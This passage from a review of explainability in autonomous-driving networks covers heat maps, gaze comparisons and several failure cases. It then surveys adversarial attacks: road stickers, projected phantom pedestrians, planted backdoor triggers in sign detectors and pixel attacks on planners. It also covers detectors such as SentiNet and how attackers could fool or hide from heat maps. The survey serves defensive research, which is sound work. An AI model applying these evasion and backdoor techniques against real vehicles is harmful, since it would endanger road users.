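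The planner without cameras drove more cautiously, which avoids many collisions in a four-second test. It stopped at some red lights, usually because the car was already braking when the scene began. Löwens and colleagues report that removing the cameras hurt performance much more on the closed-loop tests Bench2Drive and RealEngine. Their NAVSIM result shows how little a planner needs to do well on that benchmark, and does not imply that planners with cameras ignore traffic.

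*WOD-E2E* (2025), which presents Waymo's benchmark of rare situations, argues that filtering old recordings cannot replace collecting unusual events. It also criticises NAVSIM's scoring because, for example, time to collision is hard to measure for a flock of birds, and comfort should hardly count when the car has to dodge a falling scooter. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) argues for keeping open-loop tests because they are efficient and their problems come from the choice of test scenes and measures.

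Ablation can show that a planner barely responds to its cameras, but not whether it failed to detect a hazard or failed to use what it detected. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) investigated this in NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 with pairs of simulated scenes that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle blocked the lane. A probe on the model's visual activity distinguished blocked lanes from clear ones almost perfectly, yet 58.1% of the planned paths ran into the obstacle. On real recordings, removing the car's past motion changed the planned distance along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras.

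The model was capable of planning to brake. When Cercola and colleagues gave the path generator the obstacle's exact position and pushed it towards safe paths, without retraining, the share of planned paths that touched the obstacle fell to 14.5%. They explain that recorded driving hides the problem because human drivers rarely get into a position where they must brake for a stationary object straight ahead. On real scenes with a stationary object near the car's path, mostly vehicles parked at the kerb, only 2.5% of the planned paths touched it. In closed-loop simulation, adding a stationary car to the lane raised the rate of front collisions from about one run in four to four in five.

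### Heat maps and human gaze

If a heat map differs from where people look, either the network or the people may be missing something. Karim, Li and Qin (2021), in *Towards explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) for early anticipation of traffic accidents*, made this comparison for a network that predicts crashes from dashcam video. Twelve volunteers watched 100 five-second clips, half of which contained a crash, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. The researchers measured agreement by averaging a standardised heat-map score over the pixels that people had looked at:

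agreement = average of (score − mean score of the map) ÷ standard deviation of the map

If the map's mean is 0.20, its standard deviation is 0.10 and the average score where people looked is 0.30, the agreement is 1. Zero means people looked at places with average scores. Grad-CAM scored 1.23 on crash clips and 0.50 on normal ones. A variant called Grad-CAM++ scored 1.13 and 0.86, and another, Eigen-CAM, scored close to zero on both.

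Karim and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the lower agreement on normal clips. The map shows evidence of a coming crash, and normal clips contain little of it, but people still look around to navigate. The choice of measure also matters. On a measure that does not penalise maps for highlighting too much, Grad-CAM++ beat Grad-CAM on the crash clips (0.76 against 0.70).

High agreement does not make a map faithful, as the drivers' ratings of heat maps showed earlier. People also tend to look at the road ahead, so a fixed bright spot in the middle of the picture might score well. Karim and colleagues report no comparison with such a spot. They call gaze a reasonable but not ideal reference, because people can look at only one place at a time. Their volunteers were also sitting in a laboratory, not driving.

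Disagreements are more promising for discovery. In one clip, the heat map highlighted two nearby cars almost three seconds before two others further ahead began to collide. One of the nearby cars then failed to avoid the crash. This might be a cue that people could learn, but Karim and colleagues did not test whether drivers taught to watch for it anticipate crashes sooner.

Two newer projects use gaze differently. *FocusDrive* (2026) trains a model both to predict recorded driver gaze and to plan, so any agreement with people comes partly from the training and is not independent evidence. *Towards Physics-informed Spatial Intelligence with Human Priors* (2025) has general models such as GPT-4o predict a driver's gaze from the current image and the gaze maps of the previous five frames. These earlier maps can provide a shortcut, as the car's own motion can. A driver's gaze often stays in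 one place for several frames, so a model could score well by copying the last map without understanding the scene.

### The building behind the driver

Sesmero Lorente and colleagues at the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid studied two networks that monitor the driver through a dashboard camera. They used XRAI, which divides an image into regions and adds up the integrated gradients in each. They used both a black and a white baseline so that the method would not miss dark areas.

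One network that recognises emotions from faces was wrong on 57% of 2,938 portraits, although its training data had included that collection. Some of the errors arose earlier, because the program that crops the faces found none in 18% of the pictures. XRAI suggested another cause. When an angry woman faced the camera, the important regions were her eyebrows and mouth, but when she turned her head, the network relied on a strand of hair and labelled her afraid.

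The other network recognises ten activities, such as texting or drinking, and gave the right label for 97% of 2,000 frames from its training collection. XRAI showed that some of these answers were right for the wrong reason. One driver had put his phone away and was driving normally, but the frames were still labelled "checking GPS", and the network gave the same label. XRAI marked the light, his face and a building outside the window as the important regions. The collection has over 110,000 frames but only 50 drivers, and successive frames are nearly identical, so the network could learn to recognise the recording instead of the activity.

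If that hypothesis is right, the network should do poorly with new people in new places. Sesmero Lorente and colleagues took 200 photographs of seven other people, and the network classified 39% of them correctly. This result from outside the original data supports their conclusion that the collection has too little variety. It does not show that buildings caused the errors, because the people, cars and lighting had also changed. The test would have revealed the weakness without any heat maps, but XRAI gave the team a more specific suspicion, which led them to propose erasing the view through the windows.

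### Confirmation and surprise

Explanations of driving models have arguably mostly confirmed what engineers already knew. PilotNet's maps highlighted the road edge, Grad-CAM highlighted cars that were about to crash, and the Purdue planner's internal groups matched turns and speeds that the planner had received as inputs. Such results are still useful if the method could have revealed a problem, such as a steering network that relied on the sky.

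Explanations have also produced surprises, including the planner that scored well without cameras, the rear camera that another planner never used, and the obstacle that Alpamayo 1.5 registered but did not brake for. Most of them came from removing or changing an input and measuring the result. The building in Madrid is the best example of a heat map revealing a surprise by itself, but that network monitors the driver, not the road.

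The surprises also concern recordings, tests and models much more than driving. Zablocki and colleagues had suggested that explanations might one day give people a better way to drive, but none of these surprises has done so yet. Still, a discovery about data can matter more than repairing a single model, because a flaw in a shared benchmark affects every planner that researchers compare on it.

So many findings may be confirmations partly because people can name only what they recognise. An engineer who sees lane lines highlighted reports a finding, but may dismiss a highlighted bridge railing as noise. It would be better to test, in fresh recordings, whether the unfamiliar cue predicts what drivers or other cars do next, as with the wheels of the parked cars.

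## Can understanding a model make the car harder to attack?

If a driving network relies on a cue its makers don't know about, a stranger may be able to change that cue. Altering a road marking or a sign requires no access to the car, unlike making the tiny changes across a whole image that a search over pixels produces. Explanations might help engineers find such cues before attackers do, recognise a tampered image while the car is driving, or discover a trigger that somebody planted during training.

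### Stickers, projections and planted triggers

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) reports an early attack on lane-keeping in a production car, in which stickers on the road were enough to lead a Tesla into the oncoming lane. Tesla replied that this was not a real-world concern because a driver can override the system at any time with the steering wheel or brakes.

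However, the driver may not have enough time to react. In preliminary results from *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020), patches that looked like dirt on the road made the car leave its lane in as little as 1.3 seconds. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) assumes an average reaction time of 2.5 seconds, based partly on government guidelines.

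*Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) describes a larger test of such patches, on a production lane-centring system in 80 scenarios from real driving recordings. In several scenarios, the attack caused a collision every time, even with automatic emergency braking. The evidence for collisions comes from simulation and from injecting the attack's recorded effects into a real car, not from driving over a patch in traffic.

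Other attacks make the car brake. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, projected an image of a pedestrian onto the road, and a Tesla Model X braked. The car also stopped in the middle of a road when a stop sign appeared in a billboard advertisement for 125 milliseconds. A camera recording ten frames a second would capture that sign once or twice, and a human driver could easily miss it.

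*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists many related attacks, including one that made a recognition network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

A backdoor is a hidden response that somebody builds into a network before it reaches the car, for example by tampering with its training data. The network behaves normally until its input contains the trigger. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) examined a road-sign detector that other researchers had trained to read a stop sign with a yellow flower on it as a warning sign. The trigger worked in 134 of 145 test images.

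### Newer cars and planners

Altered signs look less threatening in tests on production cars than they did in the early demonstrations. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from four car models sold in the United States. They designed the alterations on public networks because the cars' software is secret. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and method, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Still, some attacks worked every time against particular functions.

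Wang and colleagues think memory may explain much of the difference. Once these systems recognise a sign, they remember it until the car has passed it, so an attacker has to hide the sign at every moment when the system could recognise it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of working at each, the sign stays hidden throughout in only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of approaches.

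The same memory makes a false sign more dangerous. If a fake sign has only a 10% chance of fooling the camera at each moment, the chance that it succeeds at least once in ten moments is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, and the car then stores the sign in memory.

End-to-end planners did much worse in tests that gave the attacker more power. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four planners on the NAVSIM benchmark. Three were versions of GTRS, the planner in which Motzkus and Bernhard switched off three units. The attacker had full access to the network and could change each pixel of the front-camera image by at most 8 steps out of 255. The planners' scores fell by between 39.8% and 80.1%, and between 25.8% and 50.7% of scenes ended in a collision.

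These planners are vulnerable because their best candidate paths often have similar scores, so a small change in the image can make the planner choose a dangerous path. Two of the GTRS versions also grade candidates for safety, but those grades come from the same camera features, so the same attack can distort them too. None of the four planners has a separate check on the chosen path. The classical safety stack in the Mercedes-Benz CLA might provide one.

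An attacker who can rewrite the camera feed may also have easier options. Tencent Keen Security Lab broke into a Tesla's software and steered the car with a gamepad, using a weakness that Tesla says it had already fixed. Bouzidi and colleagues also tested patches on other vehicles, which don't require access to the camera feed, but they added the patches to the images by computer.

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two driving networks, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator, assuming an attacker without access to the model. The simulated attacks were blur caused by sound waves, electromagnetic interference with the camera, and ghost objects added to the image. In the worst case, the driving score fell by 99%. The score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle, so nine such collisions would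 reduce a perfect score of 100 to about 1. Attacking only some of the frames still caused severe failures. All the drives used the same 1,130-metre route.

An attacker does not have to tamper with an image. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) reports that the planners UniAD and VAD performed notably worse in closed-loop tests when surrounding vehicles drove in deliberately difficult ways. A heat map that highlighted those vehicles would look normal.

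### Removing cues that a stranger can change

An attacker can exploit the shortcut in the earlier braking formula, min(1, 2v + 0.5s). On an empty road the vehicle evidence v is 0, but if someone paints a dark patch that raises the shadow evidence s to 1, the car brakes at half of full strength. If engineers discover this and retrain the network until the weight of s is zero, the patch no longer works.

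A picture of a van that raises v to 0.5 would still cause full braking, because vehicle evidence is the cue the network should use. The projected pedestrian is the same kind of attack. A heat map would highlight the figure just as it would a real pedestrian, and an engineer might conclude that the network was working properly. To find the weakness, the engineer has to test something more specific, such as whether the car still brakes when no depth sensor detects anything on the road. If it does, the engineer needs to change how the system combines its sensors, rather than which parts of the image the network uses.

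An explanation can also make a bad planner look secure. Blanking VAD's cameras hardly changed the distance between its path and the human driver's, so tampering with its images might also have little effect on that measure. Tampering with iPAD's rear camera would not affect the planner because it doesn't use that camera's images. Engineers therefore need to check that a planner both resists attacks and responds to real hazards.

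Engineers can train a network to attend to the right regions, rather than removing shortcuts one at a time. Porres and colleagues did this with their penalty for misplaced attention. Their model drove better in simulation, but the tests covered ordinary driving, so they don't show how much harder the model became to attack. To measure that, researchers would have to attack models trained with and without the penalty, designing a new attack for each.

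The result would probably depend on where the attacker can make changes. In the earlier pixel example, an image had 393,216 numbers, each of which could move the braking total by at most 0.001. Changing every number by one step out of 255 lowered the total by 1.54. Suppose attention training leaves only a tenth of the numbers with any influence, but makes each ten times as influential:

before: 393,216 × 0.001 ÷ 255 = 1.54

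after: 39,322 × 0.01 ÷ 255 = 1.54

The training gives no added protection against an attacker who can alter the whole image. It fully protects against a patch in the ignored part of the image, but a patch on a lane line or the back of the car ahead could have up to ten times as much effect as before. The attacks in this literature usually target those places. Real networks are more complex, but the example shows why a clearer attention map is not evidence of robustness.

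### Looking for small regions with too much influence

A defender can also use an explanation to catch an attack in progress. A patch that must work from many angles and on many roads needs a strong influence on the network, and that influence may show up in a heat map. SentiNet, the detector by Chou and colleagues, uses this idea for networks that classify images:

1. Use Grad-CAM to find the region that contributed most to the network's answer.
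2. Remove any parts of the region that also support other likely answers.
3. Paste the region onto 100 clean images and count how many then get the same answer.
4. Paste meaningless noise of the same shape onto the images and record how confident the network remains.
5. Raise an alarm if the region changes unusually many answers while the noise leaves the network confident.

The fourth step is necessary because any large object can change an answer by covering what was there. The heat map only identifies a suspicious region, and pasting that region into other images tests whether it controls the network's answer. A misleading map can make SentiNet miss an attack, but it can't trigger an alarm unless the region also fails this test.

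The results vary a lot between networks:

| Network and attack | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, planted trigger | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Road signs, planted trigger | 85.0% | 13.1% |
| Everyday objects, one patch | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| Everyday objects, two patches | 99.2% | 4.8% |
| Everyday object on video, printed patch | 93.7% | 9.8% |

The road-sign network is the closest to driving and has the worst results. Chou and colleagues think this is because its heat maps were coarser, so the extracted regions included parts of the sign unrelated to the trigger. If one stop sign in a million carried the trigger, SentiNet would raise about 154,000 false alarms for each correct one. Voting over several frames can help. In the video test, a majority vote over every ten frames removed all the errors, but the video was short and showed a banana on a table-top scale, not a road.

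SentiNet is also too slow to use while driving. It takes about 2.5 seconds per image, and a car at 25 metres per second travels 62.5 metres in that time.

The study's most encouraging test assumed an attacker who knew every detail of SentiNet. Chou and colleagues designed patches to fool the network while staying off the heat map, but even with the best balance between the two aims, the patches achieved both in only about 10% of cases. Hiding a patch from Grad-CAM weakened the attack, which suggests that the heat map was picking up something the attack needed. This result applies only to small patches. The detector also performs poorly on very large objects, which can dominate the network's output simply by filling the picture.

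SentiNet would need changes before it could protect lane-keeping. A steering network doesn't output a class, so the defender would have to measure how far the pasted region moves the steering. A real lane line is also a small region that would change the steering on many roads, so a detector sensitive enough to catch a false line might raise an alarm at every real one.

#### Faster detectors

*SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) looks for patches without computing attribution. It marks the most active places in the network's first layer at 20 thresholds, and a small classifier uses how the clusters of marked places change across thresholds to detect an attack. As with VisualBackProp, high activity does not prove influence on the output, but detection only requires that activity differ between clean and attacked images.

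Using many thresholds makes SpaNN less dependent on the number of patches. Themis, an older detector that covers one suspicious region and checks whether the answer changes, was 97.7% accurate for single patches on a standard image collection but 63.9% accurate for two. SpaNN was 96.7% accurate for one patch and 96.6% for two. For networks that locate objects, its accuracy on successful attacks ranged from 86.1% to 95.1%. These figures count both correct alarms and clean images that correctly raised no alarm. The image collections contain everyday scenes, not driving recordings.

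Byrd Victorica and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about SpaNN. As the attacker tried harder to avoid detection, SpaNN detected fewer attacks, but the patches lost their effect on the network even faster.

Mu (2024) applied attribution to driving video in *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection*. An object vanishing attack makes a network stop detecting the objects in the scene. Mu's defence, ADAV, compares the network's output with its output half a second earlier. If they differ too much, ADAV computes which pixels contributed most to the difference, covers those pixels and runs the network again. This tests the explanation in practice, because covering the wrong pixels would not bring the missing objects back.

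ADAV flagged 95% of frames with large patches but only 52% of those with small ones. The published accuracy and precision imply that it also flagged about 19% of clean frames, or nearly six a second at 30 frames a second. These false alarms do less harm than they would in a system that brakes, because ADAV's second step may find nothing suspicious to cover. The attack reduced the network's score on a standard measure of object detection from 0.46 to 0.22, and ADAV brought it back to 0.36. On clean video, ADAV lowered the score by only 0.02.

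ADAV therefore recovered a little over half of what the attack had taken away. It processed 56 clean frames a second on a graphics chip, compared with 63 for the unprotected network, so it avoids SentiNet's delay. However, Mu added the patches to the recordings digitally and did not test a patch designed to get past ADAV. The method also assumes that the earlier output is reliable. A real patch looks small when the car first approaches it, and this is when ADAV is most likely to miss it and store the faulty output for later comparison.

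### Finding a trigger before anyone uses it

SentiNet can detect a planted trigger only when the trigger is in the picture. A carmaker that buys a network or training data from a supplier would prefer to find it before the car goes on sale. Heat maps of ordinary stop signs can't reveal the trigger, because the yellow flower isn't on those signs.

A counterfactual search looks for something more useful, a small change that would make the network read this stop sign as a warning sign. But it can find only changes that its image generator can produce. A generator trained on clean street scenes may never add a flower to a sign, though one trained on the tampered data might. A sparse autoencoder may also have no unit for a trigger that appears in very few frames.

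Explanations are more promising when the carmaker has a second network, trained on data from another source, to compare with the first. Engineers can run both on the same images and look for cases in which they disagree. A heat map may then show that one of them reacted to a sticker, which engineers could test by painting the sticker out of the image. Checking the training labels may be simpler still, because anybody can see when a stop sign has been labelled as a warning sign. That check fails if the attacker changed the network's weights after training instead of the data.

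### What attackers gain from explanations

An attacker can use the same calculation that shows an engineer which pixels raise the braking command to find where a change would have the most effect. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* describes an attack that used activation maps to find the sensitive regions of signs. *Adversarial 3D Virtual Patches using Integrated Gradients* (2024) applies the same principle to a network that detects cars in laser scans.

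Understanding how a planner decides can help an attacker too. Bouzidi and colleagues found that the four planners they studied all end by comparing scores, and then attacked that comparison. Their attack consistently did more damage than attacks that disrupted the camera features or the training objective. Engineers can use the same finding to decide where to add a check.

Keeping explanations secret gives limited protection. An attacker who has the network can compute the heat maps, and one who doesn't can practise on a public network, as in the tests by Wang and colleagues. Secrecy matters most when an attacker can use the car but doesn't have its network, for example if the car displays its heat map or concept scores to anyone who rents it. The display would show an attacker how close each attempt came to working.

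Attackers can also falsify an explanation. When Chou and colleagues allowed changes to the whole image, they could make Grad-CAM produce almost any heat map they wanted, including one that highlighted a patch that wasn't there. They excluded such changes from SentiNet's threat model because an attacker can't make them with a sticker. But the digital attacker in *Off the Rails* can alter the whole front-camera image, so SentiNet's good result against informed attackers doesn't apply to that attacker.

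Someone who supplies the network has even more control. VisualBackProp ignores PilotNet's fully connected layers, so a supplier could hide a backdoor in them without changing any heat map. As the earlier example showed, layer-wise relevance propagation can produce different scores for two networks that always give the same braking command, so a supplier could choose the version whose map looks better. An assessor who receives only the heat maps cannot rule out either tactic.

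### Defences that need no explanation

A second sensor can stop some attacks even if nobody has located the patch. Chen and colleagues tested openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in simulation. They altered the network's outputs directly, rather than showing patches to a camera, and used error sizes measured in earlier patch studies, such as adding 15 metres to the distance of the car ahead. In the earlier braking example, the time to collision at a gap of 15 metres was 1.0 second. With 15 metres added, the formula gives 2.0 seconds, and the brakes may stay off. If the distance comes from a separate radar measurement instead, the formula still gives 1.0 second.

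Chen and colleagues found that emergency braking needs an independent sensor. They also concluded that basic safety mechanisms and human drivers may prevent more accidents than some machine-learning defences. Attacks on steering remained hard to stop, although very alert drivers did notably better.

Having several sensors is not enough to protect a car if one network combines their signals. Transfuser and Interfuser use both cameras and laser scans, and their driving score collapsed even though Sahu and colleagues left the laser scans untouched. The independent sensor in Chen's simulations could apply the brakes regardless of the attacked network's output. It offers less protection against false obstacles, because it would have to cancel braking triggered by the camera, which is as risky as letting a rule-based backup do so.

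A system can detect some false steering commands by checking them against a map. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is travelling at 25 metres per second in the middle of a straight lane 3.6 metres wide. Steering along a curve with a radius of about 590 metres would move it 0.9 metres sideways, to the lane line, in 1.3 seconds. If the map shows a straight road and the driver has not signalled a lane change, the system can warn the driver or limit the steering. It would also have to allow for roadworks missing from the map and for swerves around real obstacles.

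Engineers can also include attacks in the training data, a method called adversarial training. This addresses the network's sensitivity directly instead of relying on an alarm, but it often reduces accuracy, as Oueslati and colleagues point out. A network trained against tiny changes across the whole image may still be vulnerable to a large sticker, because the two attacks change the picture in different ways.

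Simple detectors can also do well without explanations. Nassi and colleagues trained four small networks to assess a detected object's light, context, surface and depth, then combined their outputs. The detector recognised 99.4% of projected objects with no false alarms. By the rule of three, however, the true false-alarm rate could still be too high for constant use on the road. The detector by Sahu and colleagues checks whether overlapping cameras and successive frames agree. It works outside the driving network, so a carmaker could keep it when the planner changes. However, its main version learned from examples of the same three attacks it has to recognise.

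In the few direct comparisons on camera images, methods that use the network's internals performed best. Against single patches on pictures of people, SpaNN was 90.2% accurate and Themis 87.9%. Jedi, which looks for unusually disordered parts of the image, reached 68.9%, and NAPGuard, a separate network trained to recognise patches, reached 65.9%. In Mu's driving videos, ADAV restored the detection score to 0.36, while the best alternative, which smooths the image, reached 0.30 and did more harm to clean video. Neither comparison included a second sensor. If a patch makes the car ahead disappear from the camera image, a radar that can apply the brakes by itself would not need to locate the patch.
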